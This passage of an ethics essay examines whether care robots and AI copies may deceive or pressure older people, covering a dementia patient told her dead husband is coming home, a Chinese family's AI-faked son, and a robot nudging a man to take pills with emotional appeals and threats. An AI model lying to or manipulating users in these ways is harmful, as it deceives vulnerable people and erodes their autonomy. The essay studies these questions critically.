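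Distraction works best when it fits the person. Kirtley and Williamson warn that tea and classical music may only annoy someone who drinks coffee and likes heavy metal. In their example, a carer tells Nora, who loves gardens, "I'm not sure", and then invites her to see the new tulips. But the carer knows where John is, so this kind distraction begins with a lie. Maria's robot could mention the tulips without claiming to be unsure.

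The panel's distinction between going along with a false belief and lying is hard to defend. When Nora asks whether John is still at work, a carer who goes along says that this would make sense at half past two and adds, "He's a hard worker your John!" A carer who lies tells her that John will still be at work. The panel calls only the second reply a lie because the carer starts the deception there, whereas in the first the carer joins a story that Nora has already told. The first reply avoids a plain falsehood, but it deceives Nora just as effectively, because either reply would leave her believing that her husband is alive. A robot can take an interest in Steven without deceiving Maria, for instance by asking how they met.

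### Lies on the wards

Kirtley and Williamson quote a researcher on the panel as saying that 98% of professional carers admit to using these untruths regularly. *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* reports replies from 29 of 76 psychiatrists in north-east England. Of those 29, 20 had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they thought it was in that person's best interests, and 19 had sanctioned lies by carers. In the Brazilian survey *Therapeutic lying*, most speech and language therapists had used such lies, for example to calm an agitated patient or stop someone leaving the building.

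For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), Murray worked shifts as a nurse on two hospital wards for people with moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours, she recorded 250 untruths told by 63 staff. She counted anything short of the whole truth, including jokes such as "See you later alligator", so the total overstates the number of lies in the usual sense. The researchers sorted the untruths into six types: blatant lies, avoidance, familiarity (such as calling a retired ship's engineer "Boss"), props (such as fake money), banter and going along.

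Some of the conversations closely resembled Maria's. A man asked for his wife, who had died. The nurse said she had not seen her and would let him know as soon as she did, and he walked away satisfied. Another patient was calling for their mother. A healthcare assistant said their mother was at home and fine, and the patient did not ask again.

Other lies failed. An irritated nurse who wanted to finish her medication round told a woman that her daughter had rung to say she must take her painkillers. The woman let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth but later spat them out. Murray and colleagues concluded that a lie's success depended less on its content than on whether the speaker wanted to meet the patient's needs, acknowledged the patient's feelings and spoke with genuine warmth.

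The study shows that a lie can calm someone for the moment, but not that the lie was necessary, because nobody compared it with a truthful reply given just as warmly. If the warmth was mostly what calmed the man, asking him about his wife might have satisfied him equally well. The observations also covered short exchanges, so they provide little evidence about whether he spent the afternoon looking for her.

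In 2026, Murray and colleagues turned their findings into advice in Dementia Community's *A practical guide to lying for care staff*. One example is Sandra, a woman in her eighties who keeps asking for her mother, who died forty years ago. They want staff to tell the truth by default, but they allow a compassionate lie if honesty would do harm and the person will not notice the deception. They ask staff to identify which of the six types of untruth they are using, and then to reflect on why they used it, how they delivered it and what happened. They also say that the carer's truth should matter no more than the truth of the person with dementia. This is sensible if it means that Maria's experience should guide the conversation. But Steven's death is a fact whatever Maria believes, and a carer who forgets this may stop noticing when they lie.

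### What people with dementia say about being lied to

Day, James and colleagues interviewed people with dementia and found that they accepted lies told in their best interests. Whether they thought a lie was in the best interests of a person with dementia depended partly on whether that person would be aware of it and why the carer was telling it.

The people with memory problems in Casey and colleagues' focus groups held a similar range of views. One said that lying was unacceptable in any situation. Another asked what good it would do to make a woman suffer over a death when "she'll forget all about it again". Some who at first rejected all lies later accepted lying to prevent distress. They disliked lies that the person might notice, and several feared that being lied to would leave them more vulnerable and with less control over their lives.

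Many participants accepted lies to people in the later stages of dementia but wanted the truth themselves. The two situations may differ, but Casey and colleagues also suggest another explanation, which they call "othering". People distance themselves from those with severe dementia because the prospect frightens them, and then accept treatment for those people that they would refuse for themselves. Nobody as ill as Maria could take part in a focus group and tell the participants if they were wrong. Wang and colleagues observe that others commonly make decisions about deception in dementia care without involving the people who have dementia.

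### Whether the robot should lie

The argument for lying is that it may spare Maria pain that would do her no good. *Grief, Trauma and Mistaken Identity* sets out the usual defence of such lies, which permits deception if the truth would cause avoidable harm or if withholding it would create benefits that could not be achieved otherwise. If talking about Steven calms Maria as much as promising that he is coming, the robot does not need the lie to avoid the harm or obtain the benefit. The defence therefore applies only when a tactful, truthful reply does not work.

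A robot also has less excuse for deception than a tired carer. Kirtley and Williamson describe staff who have so many people to wash and feed that they answer hard questions without time to think. Cox and colleagues consider deception harder to defend when it results from a lack of resources, as some deception by carers does. A robot that serves only Maria could listen to stories about Steven all afternoon and hear the same one ten times without losing patience. The only reason the robot in the story doesn't do this is that its designers told it to keep conversations short. They did not want Maria to mistake it for a relative, but they could have let it talk for longer and remind her that it is a robot.

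Maria's awareness may also vary from hour to hour. The inquiry heard of a woman who sometimes lived in the past, when truthful replies distressed her, and sometimes in the present, when her carers could talk to her openly. Suppose Maria asks for Steven six times a day, and one time in twenty she remembers a few minutes later that he is dead. If the robot always promises that he will return, then about twice a week she will remember his death soon after hearing that promise. She may think she is losing her mind, or she may realise that the machine lies to her and become afraid of it. Some people with dementia already suspect those around them of deceiving them, and detecting a lie gives them evidence for that suspicion.

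Carers watch for such changes in the person's face and voice, and they often know what has upset the person before. Cox and colleagues doubt that a robot could easily judge someone's level of awareness and decide when deception would be appropriate. Maria's robot monitors her mood and pulse, but a fast pulse could come from grief, pain or climbing the stairs. If the robot misreads her silence as calm, it will record the lie as a success and repeat it. Cox and colleagues point out that human carers' lies may become less effective with repetition, and the robot's may too. The robot would then have to invent new lies, which Maria's daughter might unknowingly contradict. The inquiry's panel warned that a person can become confused and distressed when one carer says a parent is at work and another says the parent has died.

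Some defences of lying don't apply to robots. *Caring by Lying* defends deception within the relationship that a person with dementia shares with an informal carer. Maria's daughter might appeal to decades of love and mutual trust, but the robot's makers have no such history with Maria. The robot also can't offer the genuine concern that seemed to make lies work on the wards, although Maria might respond to an imitation of it. Professional carers interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* were uneasy about giving a robot called Pepper the voice of a loved one, which they found fake and deceptive. If the robot told Maria in Steven's voice that he was on his way, the lie would be even harder for her to question.

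Lying can also erode respect for Maria. People who get used to managing her with stories may stop asking what she means, and a device that handles every difficult question makes it easier for her family to stay away. One advantage of a robot is that it could report every lie to her family and nurse, along with what prompted it and how she reacted, so they could see whether an occasional lie had become routine. The inquiry found that human carers often conceal their untruths out of guilt or fear of criticism, and on Murray's wards none of the blatant lies were in a care plan.

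The lie is easiest to justify in an emergency. Suppose Maria is frantic and about to walk into traffic to look for Steven. The robot has tried talking about him and offering to ring her daughter, and nobody can reach Maria in time. It may then tell her that he is on his way and that she should wait inside, while it calls for help. The inquiry's panel accepted lies told on the spot at times of extreme risk, provided that the carer reported them and others assessed them afterwards. A lie told when Maria asks about Steven calmly and is in no danger does not meet this standard.

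### Who can give permission

Maria can no longer decide whether to accept such lies, so someone else has to decide whether the robot may tell them. The manufacturer is poorly placed to decide, because it doesn't know her and may benefit if she seems content. Her family knows her better but may want to avoid painful conversations. In the nursing-home study *Care That Matters*, a resident dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. A carer said he was at the cottage with her son, although her husband had been dead for several years. Staff said they felt forced to lie when relatives had hidden the truth. In the Japanese survey, 83% of care managers favoured telling people about a spouse's death. Among those who held this view and had experience of such deaths, 44% had told the person in half of their cases or fewer. About half of all the managers gave priority to the family's wishes.

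The inquiry's panel set out a procedure for planned lies, such as inventing a visitor to persuade someone to wash. It is based on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. Carers first establish whether the person can make the decision. If so, they must respect it and may not use untruths to change it. If not, they must try the alternatives, act in the person's best interests and show that doing nothing would cause considerable harm. Ideally, they agree the plan with family and other staff. James, Wood-Mitchell and colleagues (2006), in *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, add that staff should record when a lie should not be told, if necessary for each resident. A robot would need this list in advance, because it may be alone with Maria when she asks. Cox and colleagues also ask who would be liable if a robot's deception caused harm or distress.

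Ideally, Maria would have decided how the robot should answer before she became too ill. The people with memory problems in Casey and colleagues' study recommended discussing the matter with the person while they were still aware of their condition. In England and Wales, she could have recorded her wishes in an advance statement and given a relative lasting power of attorney to carry them out. She might have written, "If I ask for someone who has died, talk to me about them. If I am terrified and nothing else helps, you may say that they are safe. Never lie to me about money or medicine, and tell my daughter whenever you lie." Specific instructions like these are more useful than a general permission to deceive her, and they would let her refuse lies from a machine even if she would accept them from her daughter.

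Such consent answers much of the objection that the lie bypasses her will, and it comes closer to the transparency Matthias demands. But the healthy Maria may misjudge what she will want later, perhaps because the thought of severe dementia frightens her so much. The inquiry heard many examples of people whose opinions and behaviour changed substantially over the years. Maria also cannot easily withdraw her consent once the lies begin, because she would have to know about them to object. Her carers should therefore treat signs of suspicion or growing distress as grounds for stopping, whatever she signed.

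Maria might instead have written that she always wanted the truth. Following this literally could mean telling her several times a day that Steven is dead. Kirtley and Williamson suggest that repeatedly telling someone the full truth could be degrading treatment under the Human Rights Act if it causes unnecessary distress, and that repeatedly lying to them could be too. Her instruction would still rule out promising that he will be home soon. But the robot wouldn't have to bring up his death each time she mentions him, and she could talk about him for as long as she liked.

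## An AI copy of a dead son that calls his mother

Maria's robot lied to someone who could not retain the truth, but a family in Shandong, in eastern China, told much the same lie to a woman who, as far as anyone has reported, could have understood and remembered it. *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum* (Yan, April 2026) described how the woman's only child had died in a road accident and the family hid his death from her. She was in her eighties and had heart disease. The family hired a team led by Zhang Zewei, who runs an AI business called Super Brain in neighbouring Jiangsu, to make an AI copy of her son that would speak to her by video call.

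The dead man's son approached Zhang and supplied photographs, videos and sound recordings, including samples of his father's dialect. According to NDTV's *Family In China Creates AI Clone To Keep Son Alive*, the copy leaned forward when it spoke, as the man used to do, and called his mother every day. She asked him to call more often so that she would know whether he was living well in another city. The copy replied that he was too busy to talk for long, and that he would come home and look after her once he had earned enough money.

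Zhang was open about what he was doing. Tangermann's *Mother Reportedly Doesn't Know Her Son Died* quotes his joke to the Chinese outlet Litchi News that he is in the business of "deceiving people's emotions", and his defence that "what we do is to comfort the living".

The copy is a character on a screen, but the method would work just as well in a robot. The companion in the old man's flat, for example, could answer him in his daughter's voice. Jane, Jack, Karen and Maria are invented, but this is a real case of outright deception, and it went on over many conversations.

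A man named Sun, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, did something similar in 2024. Lu reports in *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* that Sun's father had died of a rare cancer and that the family feared for Sun's 91-year-old grandmother, who had a serious heart problem. They told her that her son had to stay in a Beijing hospital for treatment. When she kept asking to see him, Sun said that the hospital did not allow phones and pretended to have gone to Beijing to film his father for her. In fact, he had used AI to disguise himself as his father.

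### Who was speaking

CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, gives a different account of the Shandong calls, in which Zhang played the son himself while software replaced his face and voice with the dead man's. He posted a video about it in July 2023, and the mother has since died. Yan dates the son's death to early 2025. The newspapers probably retold an old case as a new one, because the province, the heart disease and the promise to come home and "pay my filial piety to you" all match, though there could be two families. Tangermann could not find the Litchi News story or confirm it independently. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Zhang, who sells the service.

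The practice itself is better documented. Walsh (2023) reported for AFP that Zhang's clients could hold video calls with an employee who appeared with a dead relative's face and voice. Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI* describes a man from Nanjing called Yang who paid Zhang to impersonate a dead uncle on three calls to Yang's sick 90-year-old grandmother. Yang told Zhang to be brief because a longer talk might make her suspicious. Yang's mother and other relatives stayed away in case they broke down. One of Zhang's standard services is hiding a death or a prison sentence from old or young relatives.

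If CGTN is right, the mother was talking to a man disguised by software, so "AI copy" is a misleading name for what she saw. The man told the lies, so the case doesn't raise the question of whether a machine can deceive. Sætra's comparison of a robot to a masquerade costume is almost literal here. But a program could supply the words too. By 2024, Zhang's studio was already training language models on clients' data, and the voice recording it needed for a video call had shrunk within a year from at least 20 minutes to about 15 seconds.

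### The danger to her heart

The family had serious reasons to lie. They feared the news would be too much for her, and they wanted her to "enjoy her later years in peace". She had no other child, and a woman of that age with a bad heart may not have long to live. If she died without finding out, they could fairly say the lie had worked. CGTN mentions no sign that she suspected anything.

Their fear has some medical basis. Sudden grief can trigger a heart attack, and a severe emotional shock can cause takotsubo or "broken heart" syndrome, a temporary weakening of the heart muscle. But most people with heart disease survive bereavement, and the raised risk among bereaved people in general does not show how much danger she was in. The press accounts mention the family's fear but no advice from a doctor, so the family could not appeal to therapeutic privilege.

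Even a large risk would not settle the question, because the lie protects her only for as long as she believes it. Let *r* be the chance that the news kills her if her grandson tells her gently with a doctor at hand, *R* the chance that it kills her if she learns by accident, and *p* the chance that she does learn by accident. Lying is safer for her heart only if

p × R < r

Suppose discovering the death by accident is twice as dangerous for her as being told. Lying is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If each daily call has an independent 0.5% chance of giving the secret away, the total chance passes 50% on the 139th call, in the fifth month, and reaches 84% after a year. For three calls, the number Yang bought, it is about 1.5%. These risk figures are invented, and they leave out discovery by other means, such as a neighbour offering condolences. They also assume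 that she lives long enough to find out, and a family might reasonably doubt that she will.

A short delay is much easier to defend than a year of calls. The family could hide the death for two days while they arrange for the mother's doctor to be present, just as Carla might wait an hour for Karen's daughter. The promise to come home after earning enough money sets no date for telling the mother.

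### Why the calls are worse than a single lie

An AI copy that calls every day has to keep making things up, whereas Carla could give Karen a false all-clear in one sentence. When the mother asks whether her son is eating properly, how he is sleeping and when he will come home, the copy must invent answers and remember them the next day. Unlike Maria, who would forget what the robot had said, this mother can compare each answer with the last, and the excuse about money will sound weaker every time she hears it.

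The lies also affect what she thinks of her son. She believes he is alive but too busy earning money to visit or talk for long, and he can't correct that. She told the copy she missed him very much and was sorry not to see him in person. The calls may have spared her grief, but they left her longing to see him, which is impossible.

The mother does not know that her son has died, so she cannot mourn him or tidy his grave at the Qingming festival in April, as Chinese families do for their dead. In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang argues from Confucian ethics that an AI figure of a dead person could have a place in rites of mourning and remembrance. He thinks that treating it as a replacement disrespects the dead, and that depending on it upsets the balance between grieving fully and restraining one's grief. Nobody had told the mother that she was talking to a copy, so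 she could only treat it as her son.

Sparrow and Zhang (2025), in *(Re)animating the ancestors*, ask whether such technology weakens filial piety, the duty that children owe their parents. They write mainly about the veneration of ancestors, but the question also applies to this family. A stranger promised the mother filial piety on behalf of her dead son. The grandson who ordered the calls could have given her some of that care in person, and may have done so.

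If she found out, she would face the shock of learning at once that her son is dead and that the relatives she depends on have been staging his calls. She would also learn that she had confided in a stranger. Zhang says that the family allowed him to publish the story, but she could not agree to it herself. One person online accused him of "profiting from someone else's misfortune", while another was glad to see "the positive side of AI".

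The calls also make fraud easier. They get her used to trusting her son's face on a screen and never meeting him. A criminal who cloned his voice and asked for money would seem no different to her, and her relatives could hardly warn her about fake video calls without making her wonder about the calls from her son.

Zhang has a financial interest in long deceptions. Yang paid 9,800 yuan for the copy and 200 yuan for each call, so a year of daily calls would bring in another 73,000 yuan, or about $10,000. Zhang does reject more than half of the orders, and he told Walsh that he would not work with people the technology might harm, citing a woman who had attempted suicide after her daughter's death. But when the order is to hide a death, the person most at risk is the one being deceived, and Zhang cannot ask her what she wants without revealing the death.

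### What the Chinese rules require

China has regulated services of this kind since 15 July 2026, when the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026. They cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, including by video.

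The draft would have banned the Shandong calls. Article 13, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or other people close to them. The final version dropped this ban. In the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, warn them prominently of safety risks, respond to their requests for help and protect their lawful rights. Article 14 prohibits virtual relatives and partners only for minors. The summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) agrees on both points. The original ban would also have stopped an older widow from knowingly talking to a copy of her husband, which may be one reason the regulators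 dropped it.

They narrowed the rules on manipulation too. The draft prohibited false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour, which seems to describe the son's promise to come home. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that harms a user's dignity and mental health. The final Article 8 does not mention false promises. It forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests. A mother who waits and misses her son may not have made such a decision. The article would be easier to apply if she sent him money or turned down a place in a care home because she expected him back soon.

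The bigger obstacle for the family is Article 18, which requires a provider to take effective measures to inform users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the aim is to prevent people from thinking they are talking to a real person. The Shandong plan depended on the mother making that mistake. So a provider may now simulate an older person's relatives, but apparently not without telling that person.

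This conclusion is less certain if Zhang spoke the words himself, because the mother was then talking to a natural person, though not the one she had in mind. Article 18 also refers to the duty to label AI-generated content, so the borrowed face and voice would probably still need a label. A separate draft on "digital humans" would deal with this more directly, since it covers figures that a real person drives as well as those that an algorithm drives (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). 段 and colleagues add that such a figure would have to carry a prominent "digital human" label throughout. Public consultation on the draft closed on 6 May 2026.

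The Measures also leave unclear who the user is. The grandson ordered the calls and knew what they were, while his grandmother only answered them. Informing only him would not help her, the one person who was deceived, so the better reading is that the notice must reach her. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, point out that the final text dropped the draft's definition of "provider". They propose expressly listing simulated relatives among the services covered. Zhang's business very likely counts as a provider already, because it sells to the public. Sun made his videos for his own grandmother and probably falls outside the Measures.

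If CGTN is right that the Shandong mother had already died, the Measures came too late for her. If a family ordered the same service today, the duties would fall on the provider, not the family. Regulators can warn a provider and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine the provider. The fine starts at 10,000 yuan, about what Yang paid for three calls to his grandmother, and can reach 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

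## A home robot that nudges its owner to take medicine

Henry is 78, lives alone and often skips the blood-pressure pill he is supposed to take every evening. His home robot talks to him, keeps his calendar and carries his dinner in from the kitchen. His mind is sound and he knows what the pill is for. Unlike the family in Shandong, who wanted to control what an old woman believed, the robot's designers have to decide how hard it may push Henry to take the pill.

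Indurkhya gives encouraging someone to take medicine as an example of useful nudging. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say a nudge must leave people's options and incentives alone and be "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, 2024). The robot could try at least five methods on Henry, and not all of them fit that definition.

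| Method | What the robot says or does | Nudge? | Deceptive? | Pressure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | "It's eight o'clock. Your pill is due." | Yes, a mild one | No | Only if it keeps repeating it |
| Default | Brings the pill with dinner unless told not to | Yes | No, if he knows about it | No, if one word stops it |
| Social norm | "Most people your age take theirs." | Yes | If it is false or unfounded | A little |
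| Emotional appeal | "I would be sad if you skipped it." | Doubtful | Yes, if he believes it | Yes |
| Threat | "If you skip it, I'll tell your daughter." | No | Only if it is a bluff | Yes |

The emotional appeal removes no option and costs Henry no money, but it isn't as easy to refuse as a nudge should be, because refusing means disappointing a companion, or what feels like one. The appeal also implies that the robot has a feeling it lacks.

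The threat to call Henry's daughter may be truthful, but honesty alone does not make a method acceptable. The threat uses Henry's medical information to attach a penalty to one of his options. The call would be acceptable if Henry had arranged it himself, for example by telling the robot to ring his daughter whenever he misses three pills in a row.

The robot's remark about people Henry's age is a factual claim, and it may be wrong. *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* (Glasgow, Knoepke and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to half of patients do not take their heart and circulation medicines as prescribed. The robot should not make the remark unless it has figures for men like Henry.

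### How nudges work, and when they should not

Defaults work partly because accepting them takes no effort. People also tend to stay with whatever is already in place, and they may read a default as a recommendation. But Henry's default is weaker than the organ-donation rule, under which someone who does nothing becomes a donor. If Henry does nothing, the pill stays on the tray. The robot has saved him a walk to the cupboard and put the pill where he can see it, but he still decides whether to swallow it.

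People follow social norms because they treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible, and because they dislike standing out. A nudge that cites a norm can therefore backfire. If the robot truthfully told Henry that about half of patients skip doses, he might conclude that skipping is normal.

Framing means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis. Suppose that 94 out of 100 men who take Henry's pill for ten years avoid a stroke. The robot could say that 94 avoid one or that 6 have one, and the second version may worry him more because people tend to give losses more weight than gains. Both are accurate. Yet if 91 out of 100 would have avoided a stroke without the pill, either version may lead Henry to overestimate what it does for him. The honest figure is that the pill spares 3 men in 100 a stroke. (These numbers are invented.)

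Which method suits Henry depends on why he skips the pill. Suppose he misses it on 12 evenings out of 30. He forgets on seven, can't be bothered to get up on two, and avoids it on three because it makes him dizzy. A reminder could recover up to seven doses, and bringing the pill with dinner could recover up to nine. The robot should not push him to take the other three. If it shamed Henry into taking those too, his record would look perfect, his doctor would not hear about the dizziness, and he might fall. So before it nudges him, the robot should ask why he skips the pill and offer to ring his doctor or pharmacist if the reason is a side effect.

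### What a robot adds to a reminder

A phone can remind Henry to take his pill, but he can leave the phone in another room. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 studies, cites evidence that people comply more with a robot that is physically present than with a character on a screen. A robot can also choose when to remind him. It can see that Henry has finished eating, or that he is on the telephone and would wave it away.

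Persistence is more troubling. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* (2024), a paper on reminders in institutional care, describes a mobile robot that finds the user at the set time and repeats its message until they acknowledge it. Human carers persist too. In Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, the robotics researcher Shane Saunderson says care staff may spend 10 to 20 minutes talking a resident into a meal or a pill. But staff have other residents to see, while a robot could follow Henry around all evening, so its designers have to set a limit, such as one repeat after half an hour and then silence until the next day.

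The robot also collects personal data. It might learn that Henry takes his pill more readily after his daughter has called, and ask him then. This seems harmless, but the same data could show when he is easiest to push. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that people whose opinions shifted during a conversation had sounded less confident at the start than those whose opinions did not. Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, recorded speech partly to build a system that detects a speaker's emotional state and adapts its nudges. A robot that waited for Henry to sound unsure before nudging him would be exploiting a weakness, even if its only purpose was to get him to take a useful pill.

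### Experiments on robots that persuade

Ali Mehenni and colleagues tested 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school. The children talked with a humanoid robot called Pepper, a smart speaker or a human. Each tried to influence the children's choices by indirect suggestion. In the first results, the robot and the speaker influenced the children more than the human did.

Adults seem to respond differently. Kalashnikova and colleagues recruited 98 people in Paris and asked how willing they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, to adopt seven environmental habits. A human, a Pepper robot or a smart speaker then read out arguments for or against each habit and asked again. Hidden experimenters controlled the machines. The human produced significant changes on four habits, and the robot and the smart speaker on two each. This is weak evidence that humans persuade adults better,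 because the researchers counted significant results instead of comparing the human, robot and smart speaker directly. They also ran 21 tests, and about one would come out significant by chance.

Their "nudges" also stretch the term. One was the claim that French soil is unsuitable for green beans and that the pesticides farmers need there can cause cognitive and breathing problems. Arguments against the environmental option produced the clearest change on this question. If a false or one-sided scare story sways people, designers still learn little about whether an honest nudge would.

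In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, then both at the University of Toronto, asked 200 people to estimate how many jelly beans were in a jar while two small robots competed to influence them with ten strategies. For example, a robot might claim that its computer vision had counted the beans, or say that it would be happy if the person used its guess. University of Toronto Engineering reports that Saunderson expected logic to work best, but the emotional appeal did slightly better. The follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), found that emotion had significantly more influence than logic or neutral behaviour.

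In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), a robot was less persuasive when it was in charge. Saunderson and Nejat gave people difficult memory and attention tasks and let Pepper suggest changes to their answers. There were 32 participants, according to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. Some met Pepper as the experimenter in charge, and others met it as a human experimenter's helper. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper persuaded people about 60% of the time. The robot in charge persuaded women about 45% of the time and men about 25%, though with so few participants the difference between the sexes may not be reliable. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. A robot that gives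 Henry orders and threatens to report him may therefore get less cooperation than one that offers to help.

*Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), by Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to health care. A small, childlike robot played a guessing game with 135 seated people, then asked them to stand up and walk about during a five-minute break. It told half of them that moving would make it happy and gave the other half facts about health. The groups were almost equally likely to stand up (94% and 90%), but people who heard the emotional appeal stayed active for an average of 207 seconds, compared with 164 for those who heard the facts. In the first group, 37% kept going for the whole break, compared with 18% in the second.

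The effect of both messages faded quickly. Of the 66 people who came back a week later, 18 did not stand up at all, compared with 5 of the same people in the first session. Average activity fell by about a minute whichever message they heard. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found the opposite result. People who only watched videos of the robot thought the emotional messages were less appropriate and said these would motivate them less.

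The appeal to a robot's feelings, the most deceptive method in Henry's table, often works better than facts in the laboratory. But the laboratory tasks were easy, such as changing a guess about jelly beans or standing up for five minutes. Henry would hear "I would be sad" every evening for years, and the drop after a single week suggests he might soon ignore it.

### Whether robots get people to take their medicine

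Only two of the 39 studies in the 2026 review by Xu and colleagues focused on medication, while 22 targeted physical activity. The best evidence in a home comes from *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (2018). Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people leaving a New Zealand hospital with this serious lung disease to four months of standard care, with or without a small robot. The robot reminded patients to use their inhalers and do their exercises, took weekly measurements and showed educational videos. Electronic inhalers recorded each dose in both groups.

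Patients with the robot took 48.5% of their prescribed doses, compared with 29.5% in the other group (p = 0.03). When the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and earlier hospital stays, the gap remained about 20 percentage points but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot group also exercised more often. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent in hospital, which was the main outcome, or in quality of life, but the pilot trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

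The robot also alerted a physiotherapist if a patient missed more than three doses in a row, and the physiotherapist could then phone the patient. Some of the improvement may have come from these calls, or from patients knowing that a professional was watching. The alert resembles the robot's threat to tell Henry's daughter, except that the patients had agreed to it in advance and it went to someone who could help.

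Larger trials of text messages have been less encouraging. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial that randomised 1,424 people with acute heart disease. Personalised messages had no effect on whether they took their medicine, or on their cholesterol, after 12 months. One possible reason is alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing messages that come too often.

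Indurkhya cites the plan for the NUDGE trial as an example of a chatbot that helps people take their medicine. The American trial tested reminders, nudging messages and a chatbot with about 9,500 patients who were late in refilling their prescriptions, and found no significant improvement after a year. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the trial and linked engagement with the messages to better adherence, but people who answer such messages may simply be more conscientious about their pills.

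Some smaller trials did find benefits. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) reviews 19 randomised trials, only two of which tested systems based on machine learning. In one trial, 39% of people who used a phone app improved their adherence within six months, compared with 12.8% of those who did not. In another, daily text messages raised adherence scores over six weeks. Henry needs his pill for years, much longer than either period. The evidence supports trying a reminder with him and checking after a few months whether it still works, but it does not show that a robot would do better than a cheaper device.

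### Whether a nudge bypasses Henry's reasoning

Thaler and Sunstein argue that choices always have to be presented in some way. A cafeteria has to put some dishes first, and customers will take more of whatever comes first. Henry's pill also has to be somewhere at dinner time, and he will probably take it less often if it is in the cupboard. Leaving it there is a design decision too, so the designers may as well choose the arrangement that helps him.

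This is a good defence of the tray but not of the whole table. The pill must be somewhere, but the robot doesn't have to claim that it would be sad or mention Henry's daughter. The argument also doesn't settle who should choose the arrangement, and the designers could have the robot ask Henry.

In *Robotic Nudges*, Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots may nudge their owners to treat other people more justly. They considered robots that nudge only if the owner opts in, that nudge unless the owner opts out, and that give the owner no choice. In *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, Calboli (2022) cites their work in calling such robots promising, but thinks designers have paid too little attention to some of the ethical questions. Nudging Henry to take his pill is easier to justify than nudging him to be more moral, because he is the one who benefits and he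 presumably accepted the prescription. A robot that nudged him to give more to charity would be promoting somebody else's idea of how he should live.

The main objection is that nudges work by bypassing a person's reasoning. If Henry takes the pill only because it is next to his fork, the robot has relied on his inertia instead of giving him a reason. Indurkhya cites an overview of the ethics of nudging in which the various objections are all ultimately about autonomy, and a paper by William Simkulet arguing that nudging is incompatible with informed consent.

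Simkulet's point is strongest when Henry is deciding whether to start the drug, and his doctor should explain the benefits and side effects without steering him. By the time the robot brings the pill, he has made that decision, and the nudge helps him carry it out. A reminder even supports his reasoning, because he cannot weigh up a pill he has forgotten. The tray relies more on habit, but Henry can see the pill and leave it. These nudges are justified only while he still wants the treatment. If he says he has decided to stop, the robot should tell him how to reach his doctor and stop bringing the pill.

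### Telling Henry that he is being nudged

An open nudge is easier to defend against the charge of manipulation than a secret one, provided it still works. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether it does, using hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The forms came with one option already selected. The researchers told some people about this before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) similarly found that a default contribution to climate protection still worked when they disclosed it.

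Neither experiment involved a robot or a choice that people repeat every evening. But the result plausibly applies to Henry, because the tray saves him a walk whether or not he knows why the robot brings it. The robot could say, "I bring your pill with dinner because you're less likely to forget it. Tell me to stop and I will." A nudge that relied on a false claim about other people his age would stop working if the robot admitted the claim was false.

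Disclosure may still reduce goodwill somewhat. Indurkhya cites a study in which people felt more in control and more trusting when a website asked permission to share their data than when it shared the data unless they objected. He adds that people who sense manipulation often resist it, even when resisting is against their own interests. The type of nudge also matters. Ruger, Janssen and colleagues found that customers of a shopping chatbot felt more manipulated by a message about what other people chose than by a default option.

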